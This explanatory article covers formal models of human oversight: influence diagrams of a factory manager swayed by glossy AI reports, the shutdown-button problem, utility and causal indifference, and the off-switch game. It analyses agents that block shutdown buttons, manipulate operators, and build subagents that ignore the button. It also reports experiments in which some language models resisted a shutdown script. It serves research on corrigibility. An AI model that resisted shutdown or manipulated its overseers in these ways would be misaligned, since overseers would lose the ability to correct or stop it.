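# Modelling the human overseer of an AI system: chance node or strategic decision-maker

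## How a human's command can depend on an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can watch what the system does and stop it, correct it or let it carry on. Researchers study oversight partly through small mathematical models in which an AI system acts, a human gives a command, and the outcome has some value to each of them. They usually want to find out whether a system with a given objective would do better by leaving the human's judgement alone or by influencing it.

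A model of human oversight can treat the human as part of the AI system's environment, reacting to events with fixed probabilities, roughly as weather or machinery would. It can also treat her as a decision-maker with her own aims, who chooses how to react in light of how the AI behaves. The two approaches may give different answers about the same AI system because they differ in what the human's command can depend on.

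### A stop command as an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with a node for each quantity that matters and arrows between the nodes. Decision analysts traditionally used these graphs to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to work out which quantities a machine-learning system would benefit from influencing, given its objective.

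The nodes come in three kinds. A chance node is a variable that follows a fixed probability rule given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node is a variable whose rule an agent chooses. A utility node holds a number that an agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the parent's value when it chooses. If the arrows represent causes, the graph is a causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines a full model as the graph together with probabilities for every node except the decisions.

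Suppose an AI system has drawn up a new production schedule for a factory. The schedule is equally likely to be good or bad for the factory's manager, and the AI knows which. It sends her a report in either a plain or a glossy style. An engineer also inspects the schedule for her. A good schedule always passes the inspection, and a bad one fails 80% of the time. After seeing the report and the inspection result, the manager commands "continue" or "stop". If she continues, she gains 10 when the schedule is good and loses 10 when it is bad. If she stops, she gets 0. The AI's objective counts completed schedules, so its utility is 1 after "continue" and 0 after "stop".

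In the diagram, the schedule's quality and the inspection result are chance nodes, the report is the AI's decision node, and the AI and the manager each have a utility node. Arrows run from quality to the inspection result, the report and the manager's utility. Arrows also run from the inspection result and the report to the command, and from the command to both utilities. The command can be either a chance node or a decision node.

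A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for each possible observation. The AI observes the quality, so its policy could be "always glossy" or "glossy for bad schedules, plain for good ones". The manager's policy gives the probability of "continue" for each combination of report and inspection result. Once every decision node has a policy, the model gives a probability for every outcome. An agent's expected utility is its average utility over the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

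Take the command first as a chance node. The modeller has watched the manager at work and writes her habits into the model as a fixed human policy, one that stays the same whatever policy the AI adopts. She continues after every pass. After a fail she stops if the report is plain, but if it is glossy she continues anyway half of the time. Her probability of commanding "continue" is then:

| | Plain report | Glossy report |
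|---|---|---|
| Good schedule | 1 | 1 |
| Bad schedule | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The 0.6 is 0.2 for the bad schedules that the inspection misses, plus half of the remaining 0.8. With plain reports, the AI's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the manager's is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. With glossy reports, the AI's expected utility rises to 0.8 and the manager's falls to 2.

If the command is instead a decision node, the manager is a player, an agent whose policy the modeller solves for rather than specifies. Her policy is then a best response, meaning that it gives her the highest expected utility against the AI's policy. For example, if the AI always sends a glossy report, the gloss carries no information, so she relies only on the inspection. A fail proves that the schedule is bad, so she stops it. After a pass, the odds are five to one that it is good (good schedules that pass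 make up 0.5 of all cases, bad ones that pass 0.1), so she continues. Her expected utility is 4 and the AI's is 0.6. If she would treat a plain report in the same way, the AI cannot gain by changing the report's style either. Policies that are each a best response to the others form a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short.

Koller and Milch (2001) extended influence diagrams from one agent to several in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They point out that a policy at a decision node has the same form as the probability rule of a chance node, so fixing the policy turns the decision node into a chance node. A table of the manager's commands under one AI policy therefore does not show whether the manager is a chance node or a strategic player. If the AI's policy changes, the chance node's table stays the same, but the modeller must solve for the player's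 policy again.

### Dependence on value, on action and on policy

When a model treats the human as a chance node, her command may depend on how good the AI's plan is for her, on what the AI has done, on both, or on neither, but it cannot depend on the AI's whole policy.

A stop command is informative because it depends on the value of the action it would stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that is unsure whether its action would be good for a human. The robot can learn from whether she switches it off, provided that she tends to do so when the action would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against treating her as an ordinary part of the environment, since that would replace her decision node with a chance node whose fixed distribution is independent of the action's value. This is true of a chance node without an arrow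 from that value, but a chance node can have such an arrow. In the factory, for example, the manager follows a fixed policy and stops bad schedules more often than good ones. The human's policy in the paper is also a function from the action's value to the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, which is the form that a chance node's rule would have.

If the command depends on the AI's action, the model needs an arrow from the action to the command, like the one from the report. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model the human's request to shut down this way. One of the AI's decisions comes before the request and can affect it, and the request is a chance node, which they call a "structure node". They chose a chance node because they were studying the AI's decision problem, and their set-up allows any human policy, whereas the off-switch game covers only rational or approximately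 rational ones. A chance node can therefore represent a human whom the AI can manipulate.

Dependence on the AI's policy is harder to see, because it concerns what the AI would have done in cases that did not arise. The table below lists the expected utilities for each of the AI's four deterministic policies, with the AI's utility first and the manager's second. In the column that treats the manager as a player, she knows the AI's policy and gives her best response to it.

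| AI's policy | Fixed human policy | Human as a player |
|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 0.6 and 4 | 0.6 and 4 |
| Always glossy | 0.8 and 2 | 0.6 and 4 |
| Glossy only for bad schedules | 0.8 and 2 | 0.5 and 5 |
| Glossy only for good schedules | 0.6 and 4 | 0.5 and 5 |

Compare the two middle rows. Under the fixed human policy they come to the same thing, since good schedules go ahead either way and the manager reacts to a glossy report on a bad schedule as she always does. The player reacts differently. If the AI is always glossy, a glossy report and a passed inspection lead her to continue. If it is glossy only for bad schedules, the gloss gives the schedule away and she stops it, pass or no pass. She may have the same report and the same inspection result before her in both cases, about a schedule of the same quality. No arrow from quality, inspection or report to the command can produce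 that difference. (The last two rows are not equilibria. An AI whose style gave its bad schedules away would do better to write about them as it writes about the good ones.)

Koller and Milch describe a card game with the same structure. One player sees a card and decides whether to bet; the other sees the bet but not the card, and then decides whether to bet too. The second player can infer something about the card from the bet only if he knows the first player's rule for betting. In their other example, by contrast, Alice considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree, which blocks her view of the sea. Bob cannot see whether she has done it, but he can see whether the tree is sick and can call a tree doctor. Because the poison can kill the tree only by making it sick, Bob needs to know only whether the tree is sick, and his best policy is the same whatever Alice's rule is. Likewise, if the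 factory's inspection never erred, the manager would follow it whatever the AI's policy was, and a chance node could represent her without loss.

A modeller can make the human's policy depend on the AI system's policy without making the human fully rational. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a mechanism node to the diagram for the rule behind each variable, and draws arrows between these nodes so that one agent's policy can depend on another's. The dependence may be a best response, but the paper also allows for agents of limited rationality, such as one who settles for a policy within a small margin of the best. A modeller could therefore give the manager a crude rule, such as to stop trusting glossy reports if the AI's policy is to write them more often for bad schedules than for good ones.

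Recent models of oversight often treat the human as a player. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI acts on its own or asks, and a human trusts it or oversees it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both players private information and has them choose simultaneously. The human decides whether she is willing to oversee without seeing whether the AI has asked, so no arrow runs from the AI's choice to hers. Her policy can still depend on the AI's policy, because she is a player.

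### The instrumental control incentive

How the human is modelled matters because researchers use these diagrams to look for incentives to influence her. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can raise its own expected utility by influencing that variable. "Instrumental" means that the influence serves the agent's objective and is not the objective itself.

The exact definition that Everitt and colleagues give in *Agent Incentives* rests on a comparison. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, and write o for what it observes, U for its utility and X for the variable in question. Then suppose that X alone takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other action d, while everything else stays as it was, and write U(X_d) for the resulting utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X, given o, if

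E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

holds for every optimal policy, where E stands for the expected value.

When the factory manager follows the fixed policy and the schedule is bad, the AI does best by writing a glossy report, which gets it 0.6. If it wrote the same report but the command were the one that would have followed a plain report, it would get 0.2. Because these figures differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the command. When the schedule is good, both figures are 1 and the AI has no such incentive. The definition also excludes side effects. Even if glossy reports always put the engineer in a bad mood, the AI would have no instrumental control incentive on it if his mood didn't affect whether schedules went ahead.

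Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that can be checked from the graph alone. A diagram with a single decision node admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path, which follows every arrow forwards, leads from the decision through the variable to one of the agent's utility nodes. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the utility, so the two sides of the comparison are always equal. For any graph with such a path, they construct probabilities and utilities under which the incentive is real. The factory example has a path from report to command to the AI's utility, and it has the single decision node the theorem requires once the manager's policy is part of the model.

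Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that some choice of numbers would produce it, and the actual numbers may not. If the manager's probability of continuing with a bad schedule were 0.2 after either style of report, the incentive would disappear even though the path remained in the diagram. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that a diagram alone can show that an agent has no instrumental goal of a certain kind, but can never show that it has one.

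### Deleting the arrow from report to command

A proof that an incentive is absent is only as reliable as the modeller's reasons for leaving out an arrow. Suppose the modeller assumes that the manager ignores style, or the modeller has records only from months when every report was plain. He leaves out the arrow from report to command and enters a probability of 1 for good schedules and 0.2 for bad ones. No directed path now runs from the report to the AI's utility, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the command. In this model, the AI's expected utility is 0.6 in either style.

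The manager herself is as easy to sway as before. If an AI system learned from her actual commands, glossy reports would still earn it 0.8 and halve her expected gain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because it requires the causal relationships between the variables to be known. They add that many of these relationships follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. But the arrow into the command is a claim about a person, so knowing the agent's design does little to establish it.

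Designers can remove the incentive itself by changing something they do control. In *Agent Incentives*, for example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. With this objective, changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward. The arrow from posts to opinions remains in the diagram because posts still affect opinions.

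*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a related method of training an agent on effects computed in a modified model. The agent then has no control incentive on some delicate variable, even though its real environment still offers one. The designers remove the influence from what the agent optimises, but do not claim that the human is immune to it. A factory AI trained this way would rate both styles at 0.6 and have no reason to prefer or avoid glossy reports. If it wrote glossy reports for some unrelated reason, the manager would still let through three times as many bad schedules as with plain ones.

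### A player whom no report can fool

Making the manager a player carries the opposite risk, because the model then rules out the only harm in this example, the fall in her expected utility from 4 to 2. She can always follow the inspection and ignore the report, which gives her an expected utility of 4 whatever policy the AI adopts. A best response is at least as good, so she never gets less than 4 in equilibrium. She still makes mistakes, since one in six of the schedules that pass the inspection is bad when the report carries no information, but the AI's choice of style cannot make them worse on average.

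A modeller who solved this game would conclude that the AI has nothing to gain from glossy reports, because he assumed that the manager draws the right inferences from what she sees and is right about the AI's policy. The second assumption is part of equilibrium, since each policy must be a best response to the policies that the others actually follow. Hammond and colleagues also assume that all agents know the probabilities and utilities of the game. They describe this as a common prior assumption and leave it for others to relax. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the human and the AI both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. A manager who is new to the system, or tired, may well not meet these assumptions.

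Models with players do allow some kinds of influence. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) uses "manipulation" for cases where one agent changes another's utility so that the other does better by doing what the first wants. It also lists cases where one agent allows or obstructs the flow of information to another. If the factory's AI could make stopping a schedule a loss of 12 for the manager, she would continue even with one that had failed its inspection, because continuing would lose her only 10. If it could block the inspection and its reports were uninformative, "continue" and "stop" would each be worth 0 to her on average, and her expected utility would fall from 4 to 0. Correct beliefs don't protect her from either kind of influence, but they do rule out the influence that the glossy report has on the manager with fixed habits, who sees the failed inspection and still lets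 the schedule go ahead half of the time.

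## The shutdown button: the human as an event with a probability

In one of the earliest models of human oversight, which is simpler than the factory, an AI system has a shutdown button and the human appears only as the probability that someone presses it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) built the model in *Corrigibility* to study "corrigible" AI systems, which tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to correct them or switch them off. An agent that maximises almost any utility function can get more of what it values by staying on, so by default it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Soares and colleagues wanted a small problem in which this reason appears and in which they could try to remove it. They did not expect anyone to fit real systems with such a button.

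### A first action, a button and a second action

In the model, the agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it, and the agent makes an observation, o, that includes whether they pressed it. The agent then takes a second action, a₂, such as finishing its task or shutting down. For each first action, the modeller specifies p(o; a₁), the probability of each observation. In an influence diagram, the observation is a chance node between two decision nodes, with an arrow into it from the first action. The agent can therefore affect whether the programmers press the button, for instance by deceiving them or disabling it. The programmers have no decision node or utility node.

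The agent's utility has two parts. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to state what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility, U_S, is higher if the agent shuts down than if it carries on. The agent maximises U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues look for a way to combine the two so that the agent shuts down after a press, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and otherwise maximises U_N.

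Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 3. If it leaves the button alone, the probability of a press is 0.4. It can also block the button completely at a cost of 1, or press it for nothing. Its expected utilities are:

- leaving the button alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2
- preventing a press: 10 − 1 = 9
- pressing the button: 3

The agent blocks the button, and it would do so at any cost below 2.8.

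The programmers could make shutdown more attractive. If shutdown is worth c, leaving the button alone is worth 6 + 0.4c. This is less than the 9 the agent gets by preventing a press whenever c is below 7.5, and less than the c it gets by pressing the button itself whenever c is above 10. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any given loss of utility to prevent a press if c is low enough, and to cause one if c is high enough. The safe range between the two thresholds shrinks as the loss from prevention falls, and if prevention involves no loss, only c = 10 is safe. They regard too high a value of c as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

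### Any preference about the button is enough

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar result without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. He defines a "shutdown-influencing state", in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent believes that a press has probability g in the first case, a lower probability f in the second, and a higher probability h in the third. Thornley describes leaving the button alone as the case in which humans have total control over it, but that control appears in the model only as the probability g.

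Thornley's First Theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions. The agent thinks at least one step ahead. Its preferences are transitive, and its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. If it prefers one prospect to another, it also prefers a higher chance of getting the preferred one. It is indifferent to shifts in probability between prospects it ranks equally, and to tampering with the button in itself. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. Preventing a press shifts probability from a press to no press, so an agent that prefers no press will do it.

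Tampering carries no penalty in this theorem, so even the slightest preference is enough to make the agent tamper. If prevention carried no penalty in the example, the agent would block the button even if shutdown were worth 9.99.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will rarely lack one. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer, whether its run is short or long. If each run can yield from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer that short run to a long run with one. Thornley's Second Theorem implies that, if the agent can rank any two prospects or judge them equal, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, so it prefers one length of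 run to the other in at least 30. His Third Theorem implies that an agent with any patience will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal now to manipulate the button later, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

### Judgement or a random fault

A press probability of 0.4 doesn't specify why the human presses the button. Suppose 40% of tasks would harm her, and she presses the button exactly when a task is harmful. Her utility is −20 from a harmful task, 10 from a good one, and 0 from shutdown. Her expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the agent leaves the button alone, and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 if it blocks the button.

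Suppose instead that every task is good and a loose wire sets off the button 40% of the time. Leaving the button alone is still worth 6 to her, but blocking it is worth 10 because she gets the benefit of every task.

| | Leave the button | Prevent a press | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, in either case | 7.2 | 9 | 3 |
| Human who presses for harmful tasks only | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Human with a faulty button and only good tasks | 6 | 10 | 0 |

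The agent's calculations are the same in both cases, so it treats her judgement as it treats the loose wire. Adding an arrow from the task's quality to the press would represent her judgement correctly, but the agent would still value a finished task at 10 whether or not it harmed her. Information about the task from a press matters only to an agent whose objective depends on her interests, as the robot's does in the off-switch game.

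The model of Soares and colleagues also leaves out the human's utility, and Carey and Everitt list this omission as a difference from their own version. Without that utility, a modeller could see that the agent prevents the human from pressing the button, but not whether this lowers the human's utility by 8 or raises it by 4.

### A request before the choice

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the proof of Thornley's theorem but disputes what follows from it. He does not challenge five of the theorem's six conditions, although he notes that other philosophers reject some of them. People who worry about existential risk often argue that it would be hard to design a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad thinks the theorem does not support this claim without further assumptions.

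He objects that in a shutdown-influencing state, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The command changes the dog's preference, but Thornley's theorem concerns the agent's preference when no command has been given.

Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a human may request shutdown before the agent chooses what to do about the button. A request can change the agent's choice because it can be evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and because it becomes part of the agent's history. With a request in its history, an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between honouring the request and defying it. This violates the theorem's condition that the agent be indifferent to tampering, so the theorem does not apply.

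In the example, suppose a request makes a press certain unless the agent prevents it. Leaving the button alone is now worth 3 to the agent and preventing a press is still worth 9, so it complies only if it counts defiance as a loss of more than 6. If it attaches no importance to her wishes or her interests, the request gives it more reason to block the button, because the gain from doing so rises from 1.8 to 6.

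Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained a strong and general enough aversion to manipulating the button, since "button manipulation" is a complex concept and nobody can yet predict or explain AI systems' behaviour well. Thorstad replies that developers would need this special aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. He argues that an agent may fail to do everything people want without being that indifferent to them, and he asks those who believe otherwise to state and defend the assumption.

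Thorstad discusses experiments on whether language models resist being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown. The wording of a request and the reasons given for it therefore affected what these models did, and a probability that the human presses the button cannot represent that effect. But Thorstad points out that no significant harm was at stake in the task,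 so the results are weak evidence about catastrophes in either direction.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues take the agent's objective as it is and try to remove the motive to interfere with the shutdown button. They examine utility indifference, a method their co-author Stuart Armstrong had proposed earlier, which compensates the agent for being shut down.

1. For each first action, find out what the agent would do after a press. The compensation will not depend on the second action, so the agent still does whatever U_S rewards, which is to shut down.
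2. For each first action, calculate the compensation f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]. In the example, leaving the button alone gives 10 − 3 = 7.
3. Add the compensation to the shutdown utility, and let the agent choose the first action with the highest expected utility.

With a correction of 7, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (3 + 7) = 10. Preventing a press is still worth 9, so the agent no longer has an incentive to do it. Pressing the button is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as leaving it alone. Even a tiny penalty for pressing would make leaving it alone the better choice.

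The human who presses only for harmful tasks now gets 6 instead of −2. The agent has learned nothing about why she presses the button, and it would also leave the faulty button alone.

Since a press and no press are now worth the same to the agent on average, its expected utility for any first action is E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Until the button's state is known, the agent plans exactly like one with utility U_N that is certain nobody will press. The compensation must change as the agent's prospects change. Otherwise, an initially indifferent agent that won the lottery would gain a motive to avoid shutdown, and one that suffered a loss would gain a motive to seek it.

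Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this balance is fragile. Avoiding the button need not leave an AI system worse off, because the system might find a use for the button's parts or computing resources. If dismantling the button were worth even 0.1 to the agent, it would prefer dismantling it, with a value of 10.1, to leaving it alone, with a value of 10. When the options tie, the agent's preferences do not determine what it will do.

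A more serious problem concerns subagents, the other programs or machines that an agent creates. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but the extra work would slow the agent down a little. Suppose that skipping this work raises the value of the task from 10 to 10.1, and that a shutdown with the machinery still running has a utility of −50. The compensation for a press then rises to 10.1 − (−50) = 60.1, so the agent gets 10.1 even after a press and therefore skips the work. The compensation cancels the penalty for runaway machinery under U_S, however large that penalty is. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any utility under U_N, however little, to keep its subagents under the button's control.

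The method can also give the agent a new reason to get the button pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though committing to press the button after tails made tails less likely.

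Soares and colleagues note that an agent that cannot reach its shutdown button might still get its programmers to press it, by committing itself to destructive acts whenever something disappoints it. If it learned that they tended to press the button when things went well for it, it would have an incentive to modify them so that they stopped. The model still represents the human only as a probability of pressing the button after each possible first action, but here the agent gains by changing how the human responds.

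### Causal indifference

The coin causes trouble because the agent conditions on the button not being pressed, which is evidence about the coin. Causal indifference is instead based on what would happen if something outside the model fixed the button's state, which would give the agent no evidence about the coin. This intervention, written do(press), sets the variable and removes the arrows into it.

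Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, describes the method with an imaginary three-sided die. With a tiny probability, the die comes up a and a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same tiny probability, it comes up b and another mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility counts only the two rare cases, U_N after a and U_S after b. With equal weights, it maximises

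½ E[U_N | do(no press)] + ½ E[U_S | do(press)].

In the cases that count, applying force to the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to press it or guard it. It plans as if the command were exogenous, meaning unaffected by anything it does. Before the button's state is known, the agent also has reason to gather resources and put off important decisions, since it will soon learn which utility to pursue.

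The table compares the agent's expected utilities under the two methods, assuming that prevention reduces only the value of the task.

| First action | No correction | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 7.2 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Prevent a press | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Press the button | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Leave the button, but build machinery that ignores it | −13.9 | 10.1 | −19.95 |

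Under causal indifference, the agent makes the machinery respond to the button, because half of its objective concerns a world in which the button has been pressed and no compensation makes up for the damage. The agent is also no longer drawn to the arm, since the coin is still fair under do(no press).

Both methods make the agent plan as if its first action could not influence the command. With utility indifference, the agent assumes that no command to shut down will come, while with causal indifference it prepares for either command. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference blocks the path from the first action to the human's command, as the path-specific objectives in the previous section do.

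An agent may have no motive to inform the human even if it has no motive to mislead her. Suppose that she recognises all harmful tasks if the agent writes her an honest account of its plans, but that writing it reduces the agent's payoff from the task by 0.5. Without the account she catches only half of the harmful tasks, and her expected utility falls from 6 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 2. Writing the account lowers the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9.5 under utility indifference and from 6.5 to 6.25 under causal indifference, so it doesn't write one under either method. A designer who judged the arrangement by the agent's planning model would miss the human's loss. To find it, he needs another model, in which her command depends on what the agent tells her.

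Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an AI built on either method manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever she asks. The AI gains from manipulating her for reasons unrelated to the shutdown command, and a manipulated operator may fail to request shutdown when she wants it. Her expected utility is −1/4, below the zero that Carey and Everitt treat as neutral. They can prove good results for the two methods only by assuming, among other things, that an indifferent agent will leave the human able to recognise when she should stop it.

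Taylor raises two further problems, which arise because a real button is connected to the person who presses it. First, suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays 1 if the button's state differs from what the human intended and costs 0.9 if it matches, and money counts equally in both of the agent's utilities. In the two rare cases, her intention doesn't affect the button, so the agent expects a match half the time and values the bet at 0.05. In practice, the button almost always matches her intention, so the agent usually loses 0.9.

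The other problem is that people can do more than press a button. If they press it and nothing happens, they may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs (Taylor's example). In the case where the mechanism holds the button up, this resistance could lower U_N, so the agent has a motive to prevent it, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically. Causal indifference removes the causal arrow from the agent's action to the button, but the action can still affect what people do next.

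### Disregarding influence on purpose

Designers have reasons to want an agent that ignores its influence over the human, even though they know it has some. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never has an incentive to deceive or tamper than penalise deception and tampering. A penalised agent, they argue, would still benefit from changing its programmers' beliefs, and would search for ways to do so that the definition of deception failed to cover. They consider such a search dangerous even if the programmers expect it to fail. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

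*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a post on an online forum, applies this idea to an agent with two internal parts. One maximises the normal utility and plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, while the other maximises the shutdown utility and plans as if it will certainly be pressed. Both must agree to every action, or the AI falls back on a default. Each part would give up all control in the case it considers impossible, so once the button's state is known, the part that assumed it correctly takes over. Before then, each can veto anything it rates below the default, so the part that expects shutdown would probably veto a subagent that ignored the button. The post's broader aim is an AI system that a human can steer through a channel, such as a button, and that doesn't try to influence the channel or the people behind it.

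The drawback is that the agent acts on beliefs its designers know to be false. A commenter on the post describes an investment that costs 1 now and returns 10 in every later period. The part that is certain of shutdown in the next period would count only the cost and might veto the investment, even if an early shutdown were very unlikely. The reply in the discussion is that the two parts have separate utilities, so a loss for one need not be a loss for the other. Whether the agent avoids the veto then depends largely on how its designers write the shutdown utility.

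Thorstad makes a related complaint about agents that Cullen, Thornley and others have trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. He compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he would rather have kept his money, so he should not pay his taxes. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the trained agent does as well as it can for each length of run but ignores the benefit of making the run longer. In a simple game where delaying shutdown would let it collect far more coins, it would still choose between the long and the short run at random. Thorstad calls such a loss of performance a "safety tax", and doubts that it is worth accepting before anyone has shown how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters.

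Having the agent ignore its influence over the button may be worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, where the human's judgement is good and the agent's objective is not. In the example, such an agent leaves the human with a gain of 6 instead of an expected loss of 2. But she gains only if she is there to press the button and the button works, and an agent that treats the command as exogenous has no reason to protect either condition. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* concedes that the AI would not particularly care if its actions killed its operators as a side effect.

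## The off-switch game: random, value-guided and strategic humans

An AI system that ignores its influence over a shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI does have a reason, because its objective is to maximise the human's utility and her decision whether to switch it off gives it information about that utility. The usefulness of this information depends on how closely her decision follows the value of the AI's proposed action.

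### Acting, waiting or switching off

The AI (a robot, in the paper) moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action to her and wait for her decision. Or it can switch itself off. If it waits, she either approves the action, which the AI then carries out, or switches the AI off. The action gives her a utility of U, and switching off gives her 0 whoever does it. The AI's payoff always equals hers.

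The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot write down her utility function correctly, so she cannot tell the AI what the action is worth. They add that an AI with a perfect copy of her utility function might still need an off switch, because it could lack some fact about the world that she has and so propose something she knows to be disastrous.

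Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is the AI's best option only if it is worth more than 2.

### A coin in place of the human

In the first case, the human ignores what the action is and approves it with probability p. Waiting is then worth 2p, which is less than the 2 from acting at once unless p = 1, so the AI acts at once. More generally, whatever the AI believes about U, waiting is worth p times the expected value of U. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and the expected value of U, the value of acting, so waiting can never beat the better of those two options.

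Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this calculation to warn against replacing the human's decision node with such a chance node. In one version of their paper, they describe the shutdown-button model of Soares and colleagues as essentially analogous to this replacement. In the June 2017 version, they make a narrower comparison between the indifference results of Soares and colleagues and the ties between waiting and another option that occur if p is 0 or 1, or if U is 0.

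The broader description is only partly right. In the button model, a press cannot depend on what the task is worth to the human, just as the coin cannot depend on U. The agent's first action can, however, change how likely a press is. In the off-switch game, the AI can bypass the human's decision or make it unnecessary, but if it waits, it cannot affect how she decides.

Adding such a move would not make waiting worthwhile if the human still decided at random, independently of the action's value. If the AI could raise the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.9, waiting would be worth 1.8 instead of 1, which is still less than the 2 it would get by acting without waiting.

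The narrower claim is correct. Under utility indifference, the agent values shutting down and continuing equally. The same is true in the off-switch game when U = 0, so the AI loses nothing if a coin flip determines whether it shuts down.

### A human who knows the value

A rational human approves the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The AI gains 4 compared with acting at once, because the human prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10.

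In general, let π(U) be the probability that she approves an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the AI's incentive to wait as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If acting is the better alternative, Δ equals E[−U(1 − π(U))], which is the losses her stops prevent minus the gains they prevent. If switching off is the better alternative, Δ equals E[π(U)U], which is the gains from the actions she approves minus the losses from them.

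Their first theorem covers the rational human. It has two parts:

- Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the AI believes about U.
- Waiting is strictly better if the AI gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

The proof is short because a rational human blocks every action with negative value and allows every action with positive value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value for a decision-maker who can choose how to use it. The result holds even for a very confident AI. If the action were worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −10 otherwise, the expected value would be 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for waiting.

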